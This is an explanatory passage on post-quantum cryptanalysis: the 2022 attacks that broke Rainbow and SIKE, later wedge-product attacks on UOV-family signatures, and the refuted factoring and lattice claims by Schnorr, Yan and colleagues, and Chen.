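This argument was reasonable, since memory access does add to the work an attack requires, and the team pointed out that Kyber's designers had relied on the same argument. But it only helps against attacks that need a lot of memory. The team had also tried to improve Beullens's method, for example by searching for two secret vectors at once, but found nothing that reduced the work required. It concluded that unknown future attacks were unlikely and that it was "more confident that Rainbow will stay secure than before". Fourteen months later, Beullens posted the attack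 that ended Rainbow's chances of being standardized.

### A good guess

By then Beullens was at IBM Research in Zurich. His new attack starts with a random vector x and the linear map Dx, which takes any vector y to the cross term P′(x, y). Anyone can compute Dx from the public key. By the third property of a Rainbow key, Dx sends O2 into W. Both spaces have dimension 32 in the smallest parameter set, so on O2 the map acts like a random 32-by-32 matrix. Such a matrix over a 16-element field is singular with probability 1/15.06, or roughly 1/q. When the matrix is singular, O2 contains a nonzero vector o with Dx(o) = 0.

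The attacker can't tell in advance whether a guess x is good, so they assume it is and try to find o. The condition Dx(o) = 0 gives 64 linear equations, on top of the 64 quadratic equations P(o) = 0. For the second-round set, the linear equations eliminate 64 of the 96 variables, which leaves 64 quadratic equations in 32 variables. Because 16 is a power of 2, a further trick removes one variable and one equation, leaving 63 quadratic equations in 31 variables. Having about twice as many equations as variables makes the system much easier to solve. A standard algorithm converts it into a sparse linear system with about two million unknowns and solves that with about 2^52 multiplications. If there is no solution, the guess was bad and the attacker tries another x.

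Given just one vector of O2, an attacker can find W from that vector's cross terms with the basis vectors, then use W to compute the rest of O2 by linear algebra. This leaves a balanced Oil and Vinegar scheme with 32 equations in 64 variables, which Kipnis and Shamir's attack breaks quickly.

Solving the system for one guess took three hours and 32 minutes on a laptop with eight cores. An attack needs 15.06 guesses on average, which takes about 53 hours. If the first guess is good, the attack takes about three and a half hours, but about one attack in 25 would take more than a week. Beullens checked the probability of a good guess separately, using a known secret key to test 4,000 guesses without solving the systems. He found 242 good guesses, compared with about 266 predicted by the theory, and judged the difference compatible with chance.

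Solving each system took only 1.1 gigabytes of memory, so the December 2020 argument no longer helped. Beullens estimates the whole attack at 2^61 gates. Accounting for memory with the Rainbow team's formula raises the estimate to about 2^67.

Surprisingly, nobody had noticed this in seventeen years, perhaps partly because cryptographers used to describe Rainbow as a chain of three maps whose product is the public key. In his 2020 paper, Beullens replaced that description with the three subspaces, hoping to make the scheme easier for cryptanalysts to approach. In the new description, the attack follows almost directly from the third property.

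### The larger parameter sets

The laptop attack works on the smallest parameter set from the second round. For the slightly larger set that NIST was considering in 2022, the IBM Research paper estimates that the attack takes 2^8 times as much work. The same laptop would need about a year and a half, so an attacker with moderate resources could still carry it out.

For security categories 3 and 5, Beullens combined the guess with his 2020 MinRank attack. A good guess leaves fewer matrices to combine, for example 92 instead of 141 in the largest second-round parameter set. This saves more work than repeating the attack about 255 times adds. The combined attack forges signatures but does not recover the full key. The table gives the estimated number of gates, not counting memory access.

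| Parameter set | Best earlier attack | Beullens, 2022 | NIST's target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category 1, second round | 2^123 | 2^61 | 2^143 |
| Category 1, third round | 2^127 | 2^69 | 2^143 |
| Category 3, second round | 2^151 | 2^131 | 2^207 |
| Category 3, third round | 2^177 | 2^157 | 2^207 |
| Category 5, second round | 2^191 | 2^164 | 2^272 |
| Category 5, third round | 2^226 | 2^206 | 2^272 |

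Nobody can run attacks that take 2^131 or 2^206 gates, so the breaks of the larger sets are theoretical. Users could have moved to the third-round category 3 set and claimed only category 1 security. But this would have made signatures 2.5 times as large and public keys 4.4 times as large, and Beullens thought that cryptanalysts could probably still improve the combined attack. Rainbow would also have become less efficient than plain UOV, an older and simpler scheme to which his new attacks don't seem to apply, so he saw no remaining reason to prefer Rainbow.

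### What became of Oil and Vinegar

In July 2022 NIST selected the other two finalists, Dilithium and Falcon, for standardization, but not Rainbow. NIST's *Third Round Status Report* also announced a new call for signature schemes to diversify the selection.

A team entered UOV in the second contest, after nobody had entered it in the first. According to Open Quantum Safe, a project that maintains free post-quantum software, the submitters include Patarin, Beullens, and Ding, Schmidt and Yang from the Rainbow team. Beullens, who had attacked Rainbow, thus ended up defending the same scheme as three of Rainbow's designers. Ding, Deaton and colleagues had also attacked a UOV variant that Beullens and others entered in the first contest, in *Cryptanalysis of The Lifted Unbalanced Oil Vinegar Signature Scheme*.

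Three other entries, MAYO, QR-UOV and SNOVA, add structure to UOV to shrink its public keys. All four schemes are among the nine that NIST kept in May 2026 (NIST, *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*, 2026). By then all four had lost some of their estimated security.

The most important new attack came from Lars Ran of Radboud University. Most schemes in the UOV family use fields in which 1 + 1 = 0, because these are efficient. In such a field, the cross term of any vector with itself is zero, which also let Beullens remove an extra variable in 2022. Ran (2025), in *Wedges, oil, and vinegar*, uses this property more extensively. He treats the cross terms as elements of an algebra in which the product of a vector with itself is always zero, encodes the entire secret subspace as one unknown element of that algebra, and finds it by solving a sparse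 linear system. The attack reduces the security of three UOV parameter sets by 4, 11 and 20 bits, and of one MAYO parameter set by 28 bits.

Ran presented the attack in a short talk at Eurocrypt on 6 May 2025 and posted his estimates to NIST's forum the same evening, six weeks before the full paper. On 19 June, he withdrew his figures for SNOVA in a follow-up, *Round 2 (Additional Signatures) OFFICIAL COMMENT* (Ran, 2025), after Perlner and Maxime Bros of NIST told him that SNOVA's equations are too special for his estimates to hold. Jin, Pan and colleagues (2025), including Ding, a member of the UOV team, had already adapted the idea to other fields in *Security Analysis on UOV Families with Odd Characteristics*, which has a lower ePrint number than Ran's own paper.

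Perlner and Bros then found a way to attack SNOVA after all, working with five others. At a NIST conference in September 2025, Le, Bros and colleagues claimed to have broken all of its updated parameter sets in *Exploiting SNOVA's Structure in the Wedge Product Attack* (2025). The longer paper of the same title, posted on ePrint the following February (Bros, Le and colleagues, 2026), claims to break six of the eleven sets and to improve the attacks on two more. It lowers the estimated security of one of the largest sets from 310 bits to 181. Le announced the paper on the forum in *Round 2 (Additional Signatures) OFFICIAL COMMENT* (2026), and the SNOVA team replied within a day. The team agreed with the results, said it had reached the same conclusion in its own analysis, and planned to add vinegar variables to the affected sets. NIST kept SNOVA in the contest even though four of the attackers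 were on its staff. The same four helped write the report on that decision, *Status Report on the Second Round of the Additional Digital Signature* (Moody, Alagic and colleagues, 2026).

That February, another attack weakened UOV itself further. Furue and Ikematsu (2026), in *Key Recovery Attacks on UOV Using $p^\ell$-truncated Polynomial Rings*, combined Ran's approach with the other attack from Beullens's 2020 paper, which also applies to UOV. They concluded that several of UOV's parameter sets fall below their claimed security levels. In *History*, the change log of a website that compares the candidates, Thom Wiggers gives new estimates of about 128, 182 and 223 bits for the three sets that Ran had weakened, and lists one MAYO set as broken, at about 113 bits. MAYO's other category 1 set has been weakened less, but Asanuma, Chen and colleagues, in *Complexity estimates for underdetermined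 MQ systems*, lowered the estimated work needed to forge its signatures from 2^156 to 2^145. QR-UOV has lost less security. Ostuzzi (2026), in *Pseudo-Oil Subspaces and the Geometry of Underdetermined MQ Problems*, reduces the work needed for forgery against its category 1 sets by 10 bits.

Cryptographers disagree about how worrying Ran's attack is. In a forum thread, *Thoughts about Cloudflare's "State of the post-quantum internet in 2025"*, one participant called it alarming. Another replied that it would be alarming only if people wanted to deploy these schemes soon, and that new people had studied them "without catastrophic results". That is true so far, and adding a few vinegar variables seems to restore the lost security. UOV also has no outer layer for an attacker to remove. But the 2020 attacks on Rainbow weren't catastrophic either, and the February 2022 attack still followed.

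In August 2026 two members of the old Rainbow team returned to the argument about memory. Ding, Guo and Yang (2026), in *On Memory Effects in PWXL variants*, estimate how much work the attacks by Ran and by Furue and Ikematsu would take when memory access is counted. They conclude that three of UOV's four parameter sets are secure enough as they stand, but do not say this of the largest. This time they also offer replacement parameters in case NIST is not convinced. These have more vinegar variables but keep the compressed public key the same size.

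## The attack on the SIKE key-exchange scheme, July 2022

The attack on SIKE (Supersingular Isogeny Key Encapsulation) broke all of its parameter sets, whereas Beullens's attack weakened Rainbow's larger ones but nobody could run it against them. NIST had moved SIKE into the fourth round of its contest on 5 July 2022 as a possible companion to Kyber, and people liked its short keys. On 30 July, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven submitted *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH (Preliminary Version)* to ePrint. They supplied a program that computes a SIKE secret key on a single processor core in about an hour for the smallest parameter set and less than 21 hours for the largest.

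The attack needs deeper mathematics than the one on Rainbow, but its outline is simple. The attacker guesses the secret one small part at a time and tests each guess before moving on, and the hard part was finding a way to test the guesses.

### Maps between elliptic curves

An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ + x, together with one extra point that serves as zero. Two points can be added to get a third, using a rule that behaves much like ordinary addition. An isogeny is a map from one elliptic curve to another that respects this rule, which means that adding two points and then mapping the sum gives the same answer as mapping the points first and then adding them.

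For example, with arithmetic modulo 7 the curve y² = x³ + x has eight points, and the map

(x, y) → (y²/x², y(1 − x²)/x²)

takes them to points on a second curve, y² = x³ + 3x. Adding the point (3, 3) to itself gives (1, 4), which the map takes to (2, 0). If you apply the map first, (3, 3) goes to (1, 2), and adding that to itself on the second curve also gives (2, 0).

The points that an isogeny sends to zero form its kernel. Here the kernel consists of (0, 0) and the zero point. The kernel determines the isogeny, apart from a possible relabelling of the target curve. The number of points in the kernel is the isogeny's degree. Isogenies of small degree are easy to compute, and you can chain them. A chain of 137 isogenies of degree 3 is an isogeny of degree 3^137, which nobody could write out as a single formula.

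SIKE uses supersingular elliptic curves. For a given prime p there are about p/12 of them, and isogenies of degree 3 connect them into a network. A secret isogeny is a walk through this network. The curves where it starts and ends can be public. Finding a route between two given curves is the isogeny problem, for which nobody knows a fast method, even on a quantum computer. In SIKE's smallest parameter set, SIKEp434, the prime is 2^216 · 3^137 − 1, which has 434 binary digits. The best general attack before 2022 searched from both ends until the two searches met, which takes about p^(1/4) steps, or 2^108 for this prime.

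### Why Alice and Bob publish extra points

SIKE is built on a key exchange called SIDH (Supersingular Isogeny Diffie-Hellman), which David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed in 2011. Castryck's VaNTAGe seminar slides, *An efficient key recovery attack on Supersingular Isogeny Diffie-Hellman* (2022), trace isogeny-based key exchange back to Jean-Marc Couveignes in 1997. In 2010, Andrew Childs, Jao and Vladimir Soukharev found a quantum attack on that older kind of scheme. The attack was still slow, but it was faster than designers wanted, and SIDH was the response.

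In SIDH, Alice and Bob start from the same public curve. Alice takes a secret walk of 216 steps of degree 2, Bob takes one of 137 steps of degree 3, and each sends the other the curve they reached. Each then has to repeat their own walk from the other's curve so that both end at the same curve. Bob's walk is defined by a kernel, a set of points on the starting curve, and those points aren't on Alice's curve. Only Alice's secret map α could carry them there, and she can't publish α because anybody could work out her kernel from it.

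Jao and De Feo solved this with extra points, in a procedure that Sutherland (2022), in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*, sets out line by line. The public parameters include two points P and Q for Bob's use. His secret is a whole number k, and his kernel consists of the multiples of P + kQ. Alice sends him α(P) and α(Q) along with her curve, and he computes

α(P) + kα(Q) = α(P + kQ).

The two sides are equal because α respects addition. Bob now has his kernel on Alice's curve without knowing α, and can repeat his walk from there. Alice does the same with two points that Bob sends her. They finish on the same curve, up to relabelling, and derive their key from its j-invariant, a number that relabelling doesn't change.

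The exchange would not work without the extra points, but they give an eavesdropper a lot of information. From Bob's two published points, an eavesdropper can work out where his secret map sends any combination of Alice's two public points, about 2^432 points in SIKEp434. These are practically always enough to determine the map. In principle, the eavesdropper could recover its formula by interpolation, like fitting a polynomial through known values, but the formula is far too long for this to be practical.

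Cryptographers had worried about the extra points for years. In 2017 Christophe Petit used them to attack versions of SIDH in which one party's walk is much longer than the other's, and Victoria de Quehen and colleagues improved his attack in 2021. The two walks in SIKE are about equally long, so neither attack affected it.

Castryck and Decru's attack needs the extra points too. Onuki (小貫, 2022), in *SIDHへの鍵復元攻撃について*, a talk at Kyushu University five days after the paper appeared, contrasts two problems. In the first, the attacker knows only the starting and final curves, and the attack does not apply. In the second, the attacker also knows the degree of the secret map and the images of two points. Castryck and Decru solved this second problem, on which SIKE's security depended.

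### A test for a guess

Bob's secret number k has 137 digits in base 3, and each digit determines one step of his walk. An attacker guesses the first step or two, which lead to some curve E. If the guess is right, the rest of Bob's walk is a map from E to his public curve that sends two known points of E to the two points he published. If the guess is wrong, no map of the same degree does this. The attacker therefore wants to know whether such a map exists, without having to find it.

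Castryck and Decru address this by adding a dimension. All pairs of points, one from each of two elliptic curves, form a surface called the product of the curves, which has its own addition and its own isogenies. These isogenies link products to other surfaces in a network where only about 10 in every p surfaces are products, or roughly one in 2^430 for SIKEp434. Someone who starts at a product and walks away from it will practically never reach another one by chance.

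In 1997 the number theorist Ernst Kani worked out when such a walk does end at a product. To apply his theorem, the attacker needs a second isogeny, from E to another curve C, whose degree and the unknown map's degree add up to a particular total. In a small example, the extra points have order 64, meaning that 64 copies of such a point add up to zero, and three steps of Bob's walk remain. The unknown map then has degree 3³ = 27, so the second isogeny must have degree 64 − 27 = 37.

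The attacker forms the product of C and Bob's public curve, and pairs each of Bob's published points with the matching point on C. The two pairs determine a walk of six steps through the network of surfaces, because 64 = 2⁶. If the guess is right, Kani's theorem guarantees that the sixth step reaches a product; otherwise, the walk almost certainly ends at another kind of surface. The attacker can't detect a wrong guess any earlier, because the pairs define a valid walk either way. To check the last surface, the attacker computes a 3-by-3 determinant, which is zero exactly when that surface is a product.

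Each digit of Bob's key sets one step of his path. A step has three possible directions, and if two fail the test, the third must be right, so the attacker needs at most two tests per digit. *Implementing the Castryck-Decru SIDH Key Recovery Attack in SageMath* (Pope, 2022) gives the average as five thirds, so recovering all 137 digits of a SIKEp434 key takes about 230 tests. Without the test, an attacker would have to get every digit right at once.

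### What the known starting curve was for

The attacker still has to construct the second isogeny. Its degree is enormous in a real parameter set, and nobody knows how to construct an isogeny of a prescribed degree that large on most curves, but SIKE's starting curve is an exception.

The first version of SIKE started from the curve y² = x³ + x. This curve has a map to itself that takes (x, y) to (−x, iy), where i is a square root of −1 in the number system used. Applying the map twice gives (x, −y), the negative of the original point, so the map behaves like i. For whole numbers u and v, multiplying a point by u, multiplying its image under this map by v, and adding the results gives another map from the curve to itself, of degree u² + v². Since 37 = 1² + 6², an attacker who needs a map of degree 37 can take u = 1 and v = 6, then carry the map along the guessed path from the starting curve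 to E. Later versions of SIKE started from a neighbouring curve, where almost the same construction works.

If two steps of Bob's walk remain in the small example, the second isogeny needs degree 64 − 9 = 55, which is not a sum of two squares. The attacker can get round this by adding a step of degree 3 to the end of Bob's walk. The unknown map then has degree 27 again, and the second isogeny needs degree 64 − 27 = 37, which is 36 + 1. Castryck and Decru supplied a table of suitable numbers for all of SIKE's parameter sets.

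Replacing the starting curve with another public one would not have stopped the attack. Every known way of generating such a curve publicly also reveals a path back to the special one, so the attacker can still build the second isogeny. Castryck and Decru thought a starting curve whose derivation was secret might stop their attack, but advised further study "before jumping to conclusions".

### Running the attack

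The first program was written for Magma, a commercial algebra system that few people outside universities can use. Giacomo Pope of the security company NCC Group wanted everyone to be able to check the result, so he began translating the program into SageMath, which is free. One step solves five equations in four unknowns, which Magma does quickly, but SageMath switched to a routine labelled a "very slow toy implementation". Pope asked for help on Twitter, and Rémy Oudompheng found a way to avoid the equations. SageMath also repeatedly checked that the same number was prime, until Oudompheng and Robin Jadoul found ways to stop it.

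Pope published the result on 8 August, nine days after the paper appeared, and it was faster than the original. Castryck and Decru later reported improved times for their own program in *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* (2023).

| Parameter set | NIST category | First version, July 2022 | SageMath, August 2022 | Eurocrypt, April 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIKEp434 | 1 | 62 minutes | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
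| SIKEp503 | 2 | 2 h 19 min | 15 minutes | 20 minutes |
| SIKEp610 | 3 | 8 h 15 min | 25 minutes | 55 minutes |
| SIKEp751 | 5 | 20 h 37 min | 1–2 hours | 3 h 15 min |

The July and August times were both measured on one core of a 2.6 GHz processor, in a server for July and a MacBook for August. By October, an improved SageMath program took 22 seconds to break SIKEp434, according to Castryck's VaNTAGe seminar slides.

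Larger keys would not have protected SIKE. SIKEp751 was supposed to be as hard to break as 256-bit AES, yet the first program needed only about 20 times as long for it as for SIKEp434. That difference came mostly from the beginning of the attack, where the first six digits of a SIKEp751 key have to be guessed together from 729 possible combinations. Guessing them took about 14 of the 20.6 hours, and the other 233 digits took less than seven. Apart from factoring some numbers that are the same for every user, which can be done in advance, the attack's running time appears to grow only polynomially with the size of the prime.

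Microsoft's *SIKE Cryptographic Challenge* (2021) offered $5,000 and $50,000 for breaking two deliberately small versions of SIKE. Aleksei Udovenko and Giuseppe Vitto solved the smaller one within three months. Castryck and Decru claimed the $50,000 on 22 July 2022, eight days before their paper appeared. Their program broke the larger version in about six minutes.

Several of SIKE's designers worked at Microsoft, which required a detailed account of the method with each solution, so some of them had probably seen the attack before it was public. The paper's acknowledgments also include one of these designers, Craig Costello, for helpful questions.

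### The first two weeks

Two more attacks followed within eleven days, first in Maino and Martindale's *An attack on SIDH with arbitrary starting curve* (2022) and then in Robert's *Breaking SIDH in polynomial time* (2022).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 July 2022 | NIST moves SIKE into the fourth round |
| 22 July | Castryck and Decru claim the prize from Microsoft |
| 30 July | ePrint receives their paper, and a link reaches NIST's forum |
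| 1 August | Sutherland presents the attack in a lecture with a demonstration |
| 8 August | ePrint receives the paper by Maino and Martindale; Pope publishes the SageMath version |
| 10 August | ePrint receives the paper by Robert |
| 25 April 2023 | Castryck and Decru's attack is presented at Eurocrypt |

Doge Protocol, an account named after a blockchain project, posted the news to NIST's forum in the thread *Key recovery attack on SIDH* (2022). Jao, SIKE's principal submitter, replied fourteen minutes later. He had been waiting for the attackers to announce the result themselves. "The result is legitimate, and very impressive," he wrote, congratulating them. He later called the approach "really unexpected", according to Tom's Hardware's *Single-Core PC Breaks Post-Quantum Encryption Candidate Algorithm in One Hour*. Kani's theorem was older than SIDH, but nobody had connected the two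 in eleven years.

At least one product, xx network's messenger, already relied on SIDH. On the day the paper appeared, xx network told users in *Paper "An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH (preliminary version)" affects xx* (2022) that their messages were still safe because the app also used a conventional key exchange that the attack did not break. The developers planned to replace SIDH, probably with CSIDH, an isogeny-based key exchange that needs no extra points.

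### Attempts at repair

In the same reply, Jao mentioned a possible repair from a paper Costello had written in 2021. Alice would generate a random starting curve as part of her public key and keep the path to it secret. An attacker who wanted Bob's key could then no longer use the special map to build the second isogeny. Jao said the repair needed more analysis, and that "attacks always get better, never worse".

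Luciano Maino and Chloe Martindale, of the University of Bristol, had been working independently on a similar attack, as Castryck and Decru learned just before posting theirs. Maino and Martindale's attack works for any starting curve. If the missing degree is a product of small primes, the attacker can build the second isogeny from small pieces without any special map. Such numbers are rare, but the attacker can adjust the sizes until they find one. The search makes the attack slower than polynomial time, but still much faster than any previously known attack, so SIKE would have lost much of its security even with a random starting curve. Maino and Martindale also noticed that a single successful test is enough, because the walk through the surfaces contains the whole secret map. The attacker can use the walk to compute where that map sends other points and so recover the kernel.

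Damien Robert, of the French research institute Inria, removed the remaining obstacle with a theorem Lagrange proved in the eighteenth century. Every positive whole number is the sum of four squares, including numbers like 55 that are not the sum of two:

55 = 7² + 2² + 1² + 1².

Robert takes four copies of the starting curve and arranges these four numbers, with suitable signs, in a 4-by-4 matrix. The matrix defines a map from the four copies to themselves that can replace the second isogeny. Computing this map only requires multiplying points by whole numbers and adding them, which is possible on any curve. With four copies of Bob's curve as well, the walk is in eight dimensions. Each step is slower, but Robert could prove that the attack runs in polynomial time for every starting curve, without the heuristics in the earlier papers.

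On 10 August, eleven days after the random-curve version was proposed as a repair, Christopher Peikert told the forum that a two-page paper claiming to break it in polynomial time had just appeared on ePrint. He was almost certainly referring to Robert's paper.

Other proposals were designed to hide the information that the attacks use. Tomoki Moriya's masked-degree SIDH, which was already on ePrint when Pope finished his post, hides the degrees of the secret maps. Tako Boris Fouotsa proposed masking the extra points instead, by multiplying them by a secret number. Castryck and Decru confirmed in April 2023 that their attack applies to neither. But both repairs need primes of several thousand bits instead of several hundred, so they lose the short keys that had made SIKE attractive. Castryck and Frederik Vercauteren later showed that the masked-points version is also insecure for some special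 starting curves.

SIKE's designers did not try to keep it in the contest, and their website now says that "SIKE and SIDH are insecure and should not be used". One forum participant asked whether NIST should invite new key-exchange schemes. Dustin Moody of NIST replied on 11 August that it had no such plans, because the three remaining fourth-round candidates could provide an alternative to lattices. All three were based on error-correcting codes, including HQC, the eventual choice.

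### From attack to tool

Castryck writes in his slides that the attack grew out of an idea Decru had two years earlier for building a cryptographic scheme from isogenies, "so destruction was never the intention!" Other cryptographers soon started using it to build schemes too. Pope (2023) reports in *Eurocrypt 2023* that Castryck and Decru won the conference's best paper award and that speakers for all three attack papers expected constructive uses.

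Robert (2023) treats the attack as a fast way to compute with isogenies in *Breaking SIDH in polynomial time*, the slides for his talk. An isogeny whose degree is a product of small primes can be computed quickly in small steps. If the degree is a large prime, the usual formulas take time proportional to the degree, which is too slow at cryptographic sizes. The method behind the attacks needs only the images of a few points and works in more dimensions, where it can take steps of degree 2. The number of steps then grows with the number of digits in the degree rather than with the degree itself.

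Designers can now use isogenies that were previously impractical. In 2023 Andrea Basso, Maino and Pope proposed an encryption scheme called FESTA. The sender masks the extra points, and only the intended recipient can remove the mask and decrypt the message by running the attack on SIDH. The same year, Robert and three others used the technique in SQIsignHD, a new version of the signature scheme SQIsign. SQIsign has very short signatures and did not require publishing the extra points that SIDH needed. Its designers adopted a two-dimensional version of the technique for their 2025 submission to the second round of NIST's signature contest, making both signing and verification much faster.

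## Claimed breakthroughs that readers refuted within days

The attacks on Rainbow and SIKE came with programs that anyone could download and run to compute a secret key. Some announced attacks come without such a program and turn out to be wrong, and someone then has to find the error. Three such claims have drawn wide attention since 2021. Cryptographers programmed the first and saw it fail. They could test the second in much the same way, although it was meant for a quantum computer. To check the third, they had to read a long proof.

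### Schnorr's factoring claim, March 2021

RSA is a public-key scheme from the 1970s that is still widely used. Each public key contains a number N that is the product of two secret primes, and anyone who finds the primes can compute the secret key. N is typically 2,048 bits long. The factoring record set in February 2020 was for an 829-bit number and took about 2,700 core-years (Aboumrad, Widdows and Kaushik, 2023, *Quantum and Classical Combinatorial Optimizations Applied to Lattice-Based Factorization*).

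In early March 2021, ePrint posted a factoring paper by Claus Peter Schnorr, the German mathematician for whom the well-known Schnorr signature scheme is named. The abstract ended, "This destroyes the RSA cryptosystem." Gutmann (2021), in *Another paper claiming to break RSA*, told a mailing list on 2 March that something was odd, because the paper itself dated from 2019 and never mentioned RSA. Some people suspected a fake until others confirmed that it came from Schnorr, according to the blog post *This destroyes the RSA cryptosystem* (2021), which collected reactions from 3 March. Schnorr then added the sentence to the paper and corrected the spelling.

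His method starts from the same idea as most modern factoring methods. Aboumrad and colleagues illustrate it with the number 2041. Squaring 46, 47, 49 and 51 and subtracting 2041 from each square gives 75, 168, 360 and 560. These numbers are smooth, meaning they have only small prime factors, here 2, 3, 5 and 7. Every prime appears an even number of times in their product, so the product is a square. This yields two numbers, 311 and 1416, whose squares leave the same remainder when divided by 2041. The greatest common divisor of 1416 − 311 and 2041 is 13, which gives the factorization 2041 = 13 × 157.

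For a large N, almost all the work is in finding enough smooth numbers. In 1991, Schnorr proposed looking for products of small primes that are very close to a multiple of N. For example, 2^11 is 2048, which is 7 more than 2041, so 2^11 and 7 leave the same remainder when divided by 2041, and both are smooth. Taking logarithms turns this search into a problem about a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. The lattice has about one dimension for each small prime allowed, and a lattice point close to a certain target gives a product close to a multiple of N.

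The method's speed then depends on how many dimensions it needs. Good grid points become much harder to find as the dimension grows, but with only a few dimensions, and so only a few primes, smooth numbers become too rare. Schnorr claimed that few dimensions were enough. In the version he posted that July, *Fast Factoring Integers by SVP Algorithms, corrected* (Schnorr, 2021), the abstract gives 47 dimensions for a 400-bit number and 95 for an 800-bit one. It puts the work for the 800-bit number at 8.4 × 10^10 arithmetic operations, which would take under a minute and a half at a billion operations a second.

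A factoring claim like Schnorr's is easy to demonstrate. In March, the cryptographer Sweis pointed out that an 862-bit number from the RSA Factoring Challenge remained unfactored, and that Schnorr could convince people by posting its factors. Anyone could have checked them with one multiplication. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier explains in *Breaking RSA with a Quantum Computer* (2023) that the challenge exists for this purpose. Outsiders used to send in "breakthroughs" several times a year, and the challenge was a way to make them supply proof.

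Because no factors had appeared, Léo Ducas, a lattice specialist at the Dutch research institute CWI, implemented Schnorr's method in SageMath and published the code. *A comment on "Factoring integers with sublinear resources on a superconducting quantum processor"* (Khattar and Yosri, 2023) reports that the method failed for 40-bit numbers, which have about twelve decimal digits, and that Ducas's experiments showed it needs far more dimensions than Schnorr claimed.

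A failed run is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the programmer may have misunderstood the method. But Daniel Shiu also found an error by reading the paper, and Geoffroy Couteau reported that several top experts had concluded the paper was incorrect, though he couldn't name them because they had reviewed it anonymously. These reviewers had apparently worked out that the claim was wrong but weren't free to publish their reasons, so Ducas and Shiu had to repeat part of their work.

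By 5 March, Schneier had answered Schnorr's claim to have destroyed RSA with "It does not", in *No, RSA Is Not Broken* (2021). A week later he noted that the claim had disappeared from the abstract. It returned in July's corrected version, so Schnorr evidently hadn't changed his mind. Between those dates, Ducas gave a talk, *Schnorr's Approach to Factoring via Lattices* (2021), on the general approach rather than the new paper. He called it "a deep and brilliant idea" that doesn't seem to work. In his experiments, a 100-bit number needed at least 50 dimensions before the non-lattice part of the work took less computation than in the quadratic sieve, a method from 1981. Schnorr claimed to factor 400-bit numbers with 47 dimensions, though the variants differ in detail.

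### Factoring with 372 qubits, December 2022

The idea returned 21 months later, this time combined with quantum computing. Peter Shor had shown in 1994 that a large quantum computer could factor efficiently, but the usual estimate for a 2,048-bit RSA key was 20 million physical qubits, the basic elements of such a machine. In December 2022, B. Yan and 23 colleagues in China posted a paper on arXiv estimating that 372 would be enough. They had factored a 48-bit number using ten qubits. Grebnev, Gavreev and colleagues (2023) note in *Pitfalls of the sublinear QAOA-based factorization algorithm* that a 433-qubit processor already existed, so RSA seemed to be in immediate danger.

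Yan and colleagues used Schnorr's lattice. An ordinary computer finds a lattice point near the target by calculating the ideal coordinates and rounding each to the nearest whole number. This doesn't always give the best point, so a quantum computer looks for a better choice of which coordinates to round up and which to round down. There are 4,096 combinations with 12 dimensions and 2^372 with 372. The quantum computer needs one qubit per dimension and searches with QAOA, a general-purpose optimization method that may not find a good combination quickly.

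According to an account reposted by Borepatch (2023), Schneier wrote on 3 January 2023 that the paper was "something to take seriously", the *Financial Times* reported on the paper the next day, and Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, published a rebuttal late that same day. In his post, *Cargo Cult Quantum Factoring* (2023), Aaronson needed no experiment to object that the researchers had minimized the number of qubits while ignoring the number of operations, and that nothing in QAOA resembles what makes Shor's algorithm fast. Lipton (2023), in *cargo cult redo*, quotes him calling the paper "one of the most actively misleading quantum computing papers" he had seen in 25 years. Dark Reading's *Quantum Decryption Breakthrough?* pointed out that the researchers had themselves called the quantum speedup "unclear" in their conclusion.

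Aaronson's objection persuaded most people who knew the field, but it didn't rule out replacing QAOA with something better, and others soon proposed replacements. In March, Grebnev and colleagues examined the other half of the method and found that nobody had worked out how many dimensions it needs as N grows, a gap that remained from Schnorr's original work.

In July, Tanuj Khattar and Noureldin Yosri of Google tested the method by having an ordinary computer try every combination of roundings, which is slow but always finds the best one. No quantum computer could do better at that step, so if the method still failed, the cause had to be another part of the method. They also simulated QAOA for comparison.

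| Size of N | Most dimensions tried | Trying every combination | Simulated QAOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 bits | 12 | factored | factored |
| 63 bits | 15 | factored | failed |
| 70 bits | 23 | factored | failed |
| 80 bits | 26 | failed | not reported |
| 90 bits | 30 | failed | not reported |
| 100 bits | 28 | failed | not reported |
| 128 bits | 18 | failed | not reported |

Khattar and Yosri count 80 bits as a success in parts of their text but list it as a failure in their results. They also couldn't properly test the claim at 128 bits. Yan and colleagues had called for 37 qubits there, but repeatedly trying all 2^37 combinations would have taken too long, so Khattar and Yosri used 18 dimensions. Even so, a perfect search found far fewer of the smooth relations the method needs as the numbers grew, from 1,064 at 70 bits to only 33 at 100 bits.

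The 48-bit demonstration had therefore shown very little. A laptop can factor a number that small in a moment by trying every divisor up to about 16 million. In August 2023, Aboumrad and colleagues at the quantum computing company IonQ confirmed that the method doesn't scale, because the share of numbers that are smooth shrinks exponentially if the number of primes grows as slowly as Schnorr and Yan assumed. They also found an ordinary search method that beat the quantum one, although it was still much worse than standard factoring. IonQ and Google both build quantum computers, so they had reason to welcome a use for 372 qubits.

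This line of work continued anyway. *Experimental factoring integers using fixed-point-QAOA with a trapped-ion quantum processor* (2025) reports factoring 1591 into 37 × 43 using six qubits. The team believes this was the first experiment of its type to factor a particular number, since earlier ones had used the quantum computer only to find some of the smooth relations. *The State of Factoring on Quantum Computers* (2024) cites a paper announcing "a first break of 80-bit RSA" on another kind of quantum machine. These numbers are tiny compared with the 829-bit record, and a reader who knows that record can judge the scale of such a claim without rerunning anything.

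### Chen's lattice algorithm, April 2024

On 10 April 2024, ePrint posted "Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems" by Yilei Chen of Tsinghua University. Chen (2024) claimed a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for learning with errors, the problem behind Kyber, for some parameters. By known reductions, this would also give an algorithm for estimating the length of the shortest nonzero vector in any n-dimensional lattice to within a factor of roughly n^4.5. That factor is a billion in 100 dimensions, but it grows only polynomially with n, while the best efficient algorithms known could only guarantee a factor that grows exponentially.

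The claim did not break Kyber, because Chen's theorem required the modulus q to be larger than about m² times the fourth power of the noise, where m is the number of equations the attacker has. Kyber's q is 3,329, while m² alone is above 260,000 for its smallest parameter set. But Aaronson (2024), in *That IACR preprint*, warned that lattice schemes would be in a precarious position, because a further improvement of the same general kind might break them. Three of the four schemes NIST chose in 2022 were lattice schemes, and if they were broken there would be few good candidates left.

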